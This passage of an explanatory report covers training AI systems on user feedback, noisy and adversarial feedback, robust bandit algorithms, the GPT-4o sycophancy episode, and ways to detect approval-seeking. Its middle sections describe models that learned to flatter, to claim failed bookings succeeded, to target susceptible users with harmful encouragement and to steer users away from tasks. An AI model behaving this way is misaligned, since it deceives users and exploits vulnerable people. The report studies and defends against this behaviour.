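The alternative was a second small model that read users' reactions. Its input was the request and the user's response, but not the work itself, and it was not updated during a run. The first version did fairly well with users who said plainly whether the purchase was right. It accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks, which was often enough to learn how to complete a purchase.

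Kongsilp then made the users more realistic by letting them give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without comment. With the second version of the reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of those cases, the model failed to buy a pair of shoes, the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the reader gave this its top score.

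Each collapsed run had learned from one to three such failures on the first night, about as many as expected. On its first day the model would fail to buy anything in roughly 24 of 30 tasks, and about half of the users gave up when that happened. In a later test on recorded reactions, this version mistook 16% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the first day would produce about two false lessons. There were few other lessons to outweigh them, so the model learned to stop without buying. This led to more polite give-ups, and in the end at least 96% of the lessons in these runs were failures.

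The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If not, it abstained, and the model learned nothing from that attempt. It misread 1% of give-ups and polite complaints, down from 16%, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of the five runs stood between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

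By day 60 the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than the models that judged themselves. Their lessons were still mostly correct, with only 2% to 10% failures, but they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in runs judged by the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, though runs with even fewer had held their gains for two weeks in the earlier experiment. Kongsilp suggests limiting runs judged by the true outcome to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

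The last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer couldn't see the database and often sincerely thanked the agent for a change it had not made correctly. The third reader interpreted these thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, saw its completion rate on test tasks fall from 23% to 4%.

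Conversations recorded before training help explain this. On airline tasks, the reader accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so J was −0.24, and the larger model's airline score fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller model's airline score didn't change, probably because it learned from only about two conversations a day. On retail tasks, the reader accepted 50% of the successes and only 6% of the failures. But if an agent succeeds at only 11% of its tasks, as the larger model did at first, about half of the accepted conversations are failures, so a judge needs to be most accurate when the model is still bad at the job.

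Even when the true outcome was used to judge success, so that the lessons were correct, the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score in telecom, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of the drop.

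Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Without the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. Kongsilp's comparison of first nights is better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs with a separate reader, six of the seven that learned from a failure on the first night collapsed, and none of the other 13 did.

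The study has limits. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the shopping users' behaviour. The third reader's instructions were written after the second had failed, and included an example almost identical to the give-up that had fooled it. Most conditions had three to five runs. A larger model might also judge itself better. Unlike the true-outcome judge, the other shopping judges gave the model a second try at failed tasks and trained it on the comparison. The finding about customers who can't see the result is the most likely to carry over to real products, because it doesn't depend on how well the system reads people.

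### Deliberately false feedback

People who want to mislead a system can choose what feedback to give and how often. *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that a single user's votes could change a language model's behaviour for everyone.

A dishonest user is often easier to recognise than a dishonest vote. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from simulated users to train a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The model misclassified 4% of test messages when the users were honest, and 31% when half of them gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

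Ju and colleagues then trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the labels in the rest. Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. Also removing everything from users whose labels disagreed too often reduced it to 12%. This combined filter caught 83% of the dishonest users' examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed came from them. The filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when those users sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them safe. The models used for filtering had been trained on some of the same false labels.

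A user who lies consistently can still be informative. In the formula for random error, someone who reverses every answer has r = 1, so 1 − 2r is −1, and the system could recover the truth by reversing their answers again. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) has several users rate each message and uses a statistical model to infer the correct labels. In its experiments, the method was accurate even when most users lied, provided they lied consistently. But agreement between users alone can't show which of two opposed groups is honest, so a system needs other information, such as a few verified labels or the knowledge that most messages are harmless.

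Bandit algorithms are vulnerable to false feedback because they make important decisions early, on little data. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, where a program repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it. An algorithm that drops options once they look clearly worse may drop the best advertisement after a few false results and, like the bank in the earlier example, never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

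Lykouris and colleagues measure the attack by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change made to any option's reward in that round. If every reward is 0 or 1, C is the number of rounds in which the attacker changed something. Over n trials of an option, these changes can move its average by at most C/n, so a company that knows C can add C/n to its margin of uncertainty. For example, 20 false reports could make a fix that works 65% of the time appear to work 45% of the time after 100 trials. The extra margin of 20 points stops the algorithm from dropping the fix. After 1,000 trials, the extra margin is 2 points.

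Companies rarely know C, the number of false results, so Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm. The fastest copy makes most of the decisions, and each slower copy makes about half as many as the one before. A copy that makes one decision in 64 receives about a 64th of the false results, or about one if C is 64. It learns slowly, but false results are unlikely to mislead it. When it rejects an option, all the faster copies must reject it too.

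Leaving out constants and logarithms, the false results add K × C/Δ to the regret bound for each inferior option, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap. With two options, a gap of 0.05 and 100 false results, the addition is 4,000. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm that reduces the total addition to K × C, or 200 in this example. The algorithm never drops an option permanently. It works in increasingly long periods and uses only the previous period's results to decide how often to try each option, so old false results lose their influence.

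The improved bound is more useful for guiding design than for direct use, because with the constants in the proof, two fixes and a million decisions, about 18,000 customers would get a randomly chosen fix in the first period. Some loss is also unavoidable. If one fix always works and the other never does, but an attacker makes them look identical for the first C customers, any algorithm that can't tell which is which will lose about C/2 successes on average. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends these methods to ranked lists, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) extends them to choices between two answers.

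### Limiting what one person can change

These bounds are reassuring only if C is small compared with the number of decisions. A company can help keep C small by limiting how much each person's feedback counts.

Suppose six honest customers each rate 20 answers from a new version of the printer assistant and approve 55%, 60%, 60%, 65%, 65% and 70% of them. A seventh customer rejects 400 answers without reading them. If the company pools all the votes, approval is 75 out of 520, or 14%. If it averages the seven customers' approval rates instead, the result is 54%. The median of those rates is 60%, close to the honest customers' mean of 62.5%. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest rates, gives 61%.

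The median fails when more than half of the accounts are dishonest, so the company also has to make it hard for one person to open many accounts. The median can hide real problems too. If the new version doesn't work with a screen reader and two of the seven customers depend on one, the median will barely change when both report complete failure. A company that uses robust averages should therefore investigate clusters of extreme ratings before ignoring them.

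Even people with honest aims may exaggerate to get their way. Five raters might want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words. If the system uses the mean, the first rater can reduce the length from 200 words to 180 by claiming to want 0. The median would stay at 200 words.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one such rater can do almost unlimited damage to an existing training method in the worst case. But with k raters, any method that never rewards exaggeration may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under additional assumptions, raters have little to gain from lying, and the resulting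 policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and examples grow.

### What each defence discards

Every defence loses some useful feedback or time, and each helps with different errors.

| Defence | What it discards | What it helps with | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | No feedback, but some speed | Random errors | Systematic errors |
| Abstention | Unclear reactions, including many to good work | Politeness and vague replies | Sincere but mistaken approval |
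| Verified outcomes | Feedback on results that nobody can check | All three kinds of error | Mistakes in the check itself |
| Balanced replay | Surplus lessons from easy or common tasks | Loss of skill in rarer tasks | False lessons |
| Limits on each user | Extra votes from the most active users | One person's false votes | Large groups of accounts |

Abstention can correct the earlier comparison between fixes A and B, where approval was 64% and 70%. If the system ignores 90% of the thanks for failures and 40% of the thanks for successes, it counts 36.4 thanks per 100 customers for A and 32 for B, which correctly puts A ahead. But if customers don't know that a fix has failed, their thanks sound the same as thanks for a success. If the system then ignores 40% of all thanks, it counts 38.4 for A and 42 for B, and the company still chooses the wrong fix.

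Larger batches also make it less likely that one bad example dominates an update, but they offer weak protection if false lessons are common. In a variant of Kongsilp's first experiment with realistic users, each night's training required five new lessons and gave each lesson equal weight, but two of five runs still collapsed. Larger batches also take longer to collect, so live training uses staler data.

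Balanced replay gives each type of task a fixed share of the training examples. Kongsilp proposed it for the customer-service agent but did not test it. The agent had about 5.3 correct lessons a day, 72% of them from airline tasks. Giving airline and retail tasks equal shares would discard 44% of these lessons, leaving about three a day. Repeating the retail lessons would avoid this loss but would also repeat any false ones among them.

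Verified outcomes are the strongest of these defences when the check is sound, but many automatic checks are not. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were correct. Another audit sampled tasks from a widely used coding benchmark and found that, for 28.5% of them, a program change known to be wrong passed the tests.

Occasional accurate checks may also not be enough once a model has found an error it can exploit. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make learning slower rather than let it plateau. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept using the word that had fooled the faulty checker.

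Checks also become less reliable as the model changes. One automatic judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. So a company that measured its judge's accuracy before training has to measure it again on the new model's answers.

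## Detecting a model that has learned to win approval

Some customers thank the printer assistant for a fix that failed, and a warm apology or a confident claim of success can lead more of them to do this. Because the feedback measures approval, training on it reinforces whatever behavior wins approval, even if the printer still doesn't work.

With q for the share of problems solved, and f and m again for the chances that a customer approves of a failure and rejects a success, the approval rate is

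q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

If q is 0.6, m is 0.1 and f is 0.3, approval is 66%. Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to approval, and raising f by one point adds 0.4. Solving more problems has the larger effect, but it may take an ability the model doesn't have, while a more soothing closing sentence is easy to find by trial and error. If such sentences raise f to 0.7, approval rises to 82% even though the model fixes no more printers. Raising q by one point would then add only 0.2 points, because customers approve of most failures anyway. As the model gets better at winning undeserved approval, training therefore rewards better work less.

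The update rule makes whatever behavior preceded approval more likely, so a model can learn to win approval without planning to. Such updates reinforced affectionate goodbyes in Meta's chatbot and needless questions in Cursor's Composer.

Different kinds of influence need different tests. Flattery changes how the customer feels about the exchange, for example when the assistant praises and accepts a wrong guess about the fault. "Sycophancy" usually means this kind of flattery and unwarranted agreement. Concealment changes what the customer knows, as when the assistant says it has ordered a part although the order failed. The assistant can also change what the customer wants, perhaps by persuading them that they never needed colour printing. Checking the order would expose the concealment, but checking whether the printer does what the customer now wants would not expose the persuasion.

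### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was trained partly on user feedback before its release, but the model did not keep learning while people used it.

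OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes such as fresher data and updates to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

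Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can together make it favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, and two new signals both score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with 15% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.77 to 0.73. If both are added and each get 15%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.74.

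OpenAI said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. It didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs reward contributed is unknown.

Before the launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag the problem either, because some of the experts were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Some did say that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the measurements and launched the update despite this unease, which it later called the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on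 Sunday 27 April, then started a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

Press reports describe a stronger warning. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the investigation's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the more agreeable version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the older version OpenAI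 restored also had problems with sycophancy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is sensible, but if press reports are right, the flattering version also did well on return visits, so OpenAI would need a better measure of long-term satisfaction than whether people come back. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give hands-on testing more weight, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

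### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced similar and much worse behaviour in a controlled experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, in four simulated settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
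|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels drawn to gambling, drugs, theft or violence | Encourage them |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

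In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired answers. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

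At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave the model a short profile of each user. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the other users properly.

Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a model learns, because the model can learn to answer different kinds of users differently. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest answers and 20% of encouraging ones, while the susceptible 2% of users approve of 40% of honest answers and 90% of encouraging ones. Giving everyone honest answers earns 79.2% approval, and giving everyone encouraging answers earns 21.4%. Giving encouraging answers only to the susceptible users and honest answers to the rest earns 80.2%. Anyone monitoring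 the overall approval rate would see a gain of one percentage point over honest answers for everyone.

The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target these users without such descriptions. When half of the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour to identify them. When there was no initial difference between users, it used the conversation to tell them apart, though less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

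Mixing standard safety examples into every training round reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, these examples improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity without making it less harmful, which made the problem harder to notice.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had access to the tool's error and instructions that defined hiding an error from the user as deception, but it still missed much of this steering. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed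 most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

The study used simulated users, who may have rewarded bad answers far more consistently than real people would. Williams and colleagues concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They reply that training on real users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, and that their argument needs only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback. They also cite a study from the same period in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. They make a convincing case that such feedback can teach a model to win approval with bad answers, but a company can't tell from their work how often its own users would reward them.

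### What real users reward

More recent studies of real users have had mixed results. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

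Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they already regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". Users can give low ratings when they recognise harm, but someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to complain. These figures are only correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

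The researchers also tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would select for this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited it, generated 32 answers to each, and picked those the reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of problematic answers much. Including other aims in the reward seems to have removed most of the incentive to give such answers, but it did not create an incentive to avoid them.

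Experiments can show whether flattery itself causes approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine themselves in a conflict and showed them sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. The sycophantic replies raised quality ratings by about 0.6 points, from 4.9, and people's rated likelihood of returning by 0.8 points, from 4.2. They also made people more certain that they were in the right and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.3 points. A company that chose between the two versions based on approval and intended return would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

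In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, but on average the conversation still moved choices away from that leaning. They suggest that the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, this effect weakened, and people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

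The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but soon get tired of it, or if they want it more in a quarrel than in an investment decision. Either way, average users may limit how far training on approval can push a model towards flattery. They can't limit concealment this way, because they don't see it. A minority may also want far more flattery than the average user. In chat logs from people caught in delusional spirals, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages told users that they or their ideas were of grand significance. Such logs are highly selected, so the figure doesn't measure how common these messages are in ordinary conversations.

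### Rewards that penalise approval-seeking

Developers can also train directly against sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model had a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are better evidence because a model can learn to score well under a particular method without improving much otherwise.

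OpenAI also trained GPT-5's reasoning model not to conceal failure, by giving it tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. When its browsing tools were broken, it gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When a question referred to an image that wasn't there, the rates were 9% and 87%. This training addresses the cause of the booking problem, because the developer knows the tool has failed and doesn't have to rely on the user to find out.

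Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, compared several remedies in a harder case, where the task itself was to persuade. Their models played prosecutors in historical London trials and had to convince a simulated juror using only the evidence provided. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. After 100 training steps with a juror who was hard to convince, invented claims per trial had risen from about one to more than six.

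The best remedy combined written guidance on acceptable arguments, a few clean examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. Teaching the model to recognise invented claims didn't reliably help by itself. The experiment used the same kind of training as Williams and colleagues, and this training strengthened dishonest tactics that worked. It was not a replication, because the reward was for persuasion rather than approval.

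### Comparing approval with what happened

A company can look for concealment by measuring how often users approve of failed work. Suppose the printer company verifies 1,000 outcomes for each version of its assistant. Both versions solve 600 problems, but customers approve of 120 of the old version's 400 failures and 200 of the new version's. The overall approval rate may have risen by eight points, which looks like progress, but approval after failure has risen from 30% to 50%. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a change that large takes about 100 failures per version, or 250 verified outcomes if 40% of attempts fail.

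The outcome has to be checked against a source that the assistant's words can't influence, such as the booking database or a test print, because a customer on the phone may still believe what the assistant told them. Developers can also deliberately cause failures in a test environment, as OpenAI did with broken tools, and count how often the model mentions them.

Testing should include a check for whether the model steers users away from tasks it can't complete. In the booking setting, developers could run the same conversations with a working tool and with a broken one, then compare how often the model advises against the trip. A broken tool has no effect on the weather in New York, so any consistent difference is suspicious.

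### Looking at small groups

If a new version mistreats 2% of users, a random sample of 500 conversations will include only about ten with those users. A company that suspects the model is mistreating a particular group should therefore draw a separate sample from that group. New users, people in distress and people who mention money trouble are reasonable groups to start with.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, used a more precise method to study assistants that businesses had secretly told to promote a certain option. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across nine open models, the hidden goal made assistants use the customer's situation as a sales argument more often, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for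 customers with money trouble than for those without. The business's instruction caused this, not feedback training, but the same comparison can test a new checkpoint.

For example, suppose the old version encourages an unwise purchase in 4% of replies to customers with money trouble and 3% of replies to other customers, and the new version does so in 12% and 5%. The increase specific to customers with money trouble is (12 − 4) − (5 − 3), or 6 percentage points, because subtracting the second group's increase removes any general rise in sales talk.

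Automatic detectors can help find groups nobody thought of, but they make many mistakes. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained could tell exploitative from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, on test sets where guessing would score 50%. General-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%, and the trained detectors did worse on vulnerabilities that weren't in their training data. If 1% of replies are exploitative and a detector is right 79% of the time on both kinds, only about 4% of the replies it flags will be exploitative. The detector can still reduce the number of replies people need to read.

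Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged answers from the conversations used in training, because other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. A developer could start with the conversations where approval rose most between the old version of the model and the new one. This would have worked in the favourite colours example, since no list of vulnerable groups would include favourite colours.

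### Asking again later

Asking users about the advice a week later can reveal regret that a thumbs-up misses. The company should ask a random sample of everyone who used the assistant, including those who never came back, whether the advice helped and whether they would follow it again. Return visits are a poor substitute for these answers because people may come back for the flattery or because their problem is still there.

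Measuring users' satisfaction later won't reveal a false belief they still hold or a change in what they want. Conlon and Schwardmann's design is more useful for detecting these. Before the conversation, the company would ask some users what they are inclined to do. It would then assign them at random to the old version, the new version or no assistant, and compare their final choices. If the new version moves people towards whatever earns it approval, and the information it gives them doesn't justify the change, it is probably influencing their preferences. Someone still has to judge what counts as good information, since helpful advice changes people's minds too.

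### Testing for agreement with false claims

Evaluators usually test for sycophancy by asking the model a factual question in three forms: alone, with a hint that the user believes a particular wrong answer, and with a hint that the user believes the right one. If accuracy is 80% without a hint and 60% with the wrong hint, the user's opinion has lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The right hint is included because a model that has learned to contradict everyone would do well when the user is wrong but badly when the user is right.

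Williams and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their harmful models and often found no change from before training. When only 2% of the therapy users had been susceptible, the scores did not change at all. A good result therefore rules out general sycophancy but not sycophancy targeted at susceptible users. Developers should repeat the test inside realistic conversations, with user profiles and saved memories, and include claims about the user's life, such as that their colleagues are plotting against them.

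A test should measure false agreement separately from cheerfulness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has users rate a chatbot separately for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots built to be sycophantic scored 2.2 standard deviations higher than the others on uncritical agreement but only about 0.5 higher on excitement. A company that only made its chatbot sound less excited would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

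A model shouldn't be used to judge its own honesty. Wei and colleagues found that their models got worse at recognising invented claims as training continued, even on the same set of claims. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. A separate judge is safer, as long as its scores aren't also used as the training reward. A developer who trains against sycophancy, as OpenAI did, needs a second set of prompts and a second judge, both kept out of training.

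## Fitting decisions to the individual user

Training on approval can teach a model to pick out susceptible users, but a system also has to treat users differently to serve their different needs. Suppose half of the printer company's customers have a new printer and half have an old one. Fix A works for 60% of each group, while fix B works for 90% of the new printers and 40% of the old ones. Using B for everyone solves 65% of problems, but using B for new printers and A for old ones solves 75%.

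A system can fit its decisions to each user with a contextual bandit, which predicts the reward for each action from facts about the user, chooses an action, and corrects its predictions when the feedback arrives.

### LinUCB

LinUCB extends the uncertainty bonus of UCB1 to users who differ from one another. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced the algorithm and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page. LinUCB describes each user by a short list of numbers, x. In the Yahoo test, five of these measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1.

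For each article, LinUCB keeps a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list b, which starts at zero. Each visit has five steps:

1. Look up the user's list x.
2. For every article, estimate the coefficients θ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls estimates towards zero when there are few data.
3. Give each article the score xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The first term is the predicted chance of a click, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, whose size depends on the chosen number α.
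4. Show the article with the highest score, and record a reward r of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
5. For that article only, add xxᵀ to A and rx to b.

Suppose there are just two groups, sports fans and other readers, and no constant. Nine sports fans saw an article about a cup final, and three clicked. One reader from the other group saw it and didn't click. A then has 10 and 2 on its diagonal, b is (3, 0), and the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.

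The next visitor's list is (0.8, 0.2), so they are mostly a sports fan. Their predicted chance of clicking on the cup final article is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The square root is √(0.64/10 + 0.04/2), or 0.29, so with α at 0.5 the bonus is 0.14 and the total score is 0.38. An older article was shown to 99 readers in each group and got 30 clicks from sports fans and 10 from the others. Its prediction is slightly higher, at 26%, but its bonus is only 0.04. Its total is 0.30, so LinUCB shows the cup final article.

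If the visitor clicks, the predicted click rate for similar visitors rises from 24% to 30%; otherwise, it falls to 22%. A click also raises the prediction for other readers from 0 to 7%, although none of them has clicked, because this visitor partly resembles them and the system has almost no data about them.

Li and colleagues also designed a hybrid version, which adds coefficients that all articles share. A click on one football article then changes the predictions for other football articles, including new ones.

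### The Yahoo experiment

In May 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a random share of its visitors. The researchers tuned the algorithms on 4.7 million of these events from one day and tested them on about 36 million from a later week. They replayed the log instead of running the algorithms on live visitors. Whenever an algorithm chose the article that the visitor had seen, they gave it the result and let it learn, and they skipped all other events. With 20 articles to choose from, this keeps about one event in 20, but the average result is unbiased as long as visits are independent.

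The table shows click rates as multiples of the rate for random articles. It covers the part of the test in which the system showed its current best choice without exploring. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Method | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring who the user is | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| UCB, ignoring who the user is | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| UCB, run separately for five groups | 1.78 | 1.40 |
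| LinUCB | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB with shared coefficients | 1.73 | 1.48 |

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy. It also beat a policy that knew every article's overall click rate in advance but ignored the user. However, running a separate bandit for each of the five groups of readers did almost as well, so the gain came mostly from sorting readers into groups rather than from finer personalization. The shared coefficients improved results when data were scarce and slightly worsened them when data were plentiful.

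### One model for all, or one for each

Partial pooling starts each user's estimate at the population average and adjusts it as that user's own results arrive. It is a compromise between a single model for everyone, which has plenty of data but ignores differences between users, and a separate model for each user, which can capture those differences but starts with no data.

Let μ be the population mean and m the number of trials that this starting point, the prior, is worth. After s successes in n trials, the estimate for the user is

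(mμ + s) / (m + n).

Suppose users of a health app respond to half of its reminders on average, and the prior counts as 12 trials. If a user responds to all of their first four reminders, their estimated response rate is (6 + 4)/(12 + 4), or 0.625, rather than 1. The estimate for a new user is 0.5. After 12 trials, the user's own record and the population mean have equal weight.

The right value of m depends on how much users differ. If their true rates follow a beta distribution with mean μ and variance v, then m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. The prior should be worth 12 trials if the standard deviation between users is about 14 percentage points, 99 trials if it is 5 points, and three if it is 25 points. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the 14-point case, in percentage points.

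| Trials per user | Same estimate for all | User's own record only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 140 | 14 | 4 | 4 |

Partial pooling is never worse on average here, but it can be much worse for unusual users. Suppose the app should stop reminding anyone who responds less than 20% of the time. A user who never responds will get 19 useless reminders before their estimated response rate falls below that level. Relying only on each user's own record would stop the reminders after one is ignored, but it would also cut off half of the average users after their first reminder. If the app knows something relevant about a user, it is better to start their estimate at the average for similar people.

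Personalising the choice between two actions takes even more data, because the system must estimate the difference between their results. If a user gets 70 reminders and 70 periods without one, and acts about half of the time in each case, the standard error of the difference is 8.5 percentage points. Even after these 140 decisions, the system could not reliably tell from that user's data alone whether reminders help, unless the effect was very large.

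### HeartSteps and Oralytics

This shortage of data is a serious problem for health apps. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm used in HeartSteps, which encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's current setting. Its reward is based on the user's physical activity. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, so the probability that it sends a suggestion equals the estimated probability that sending is better than not sending. It never sends a suggestion while the user is driving.

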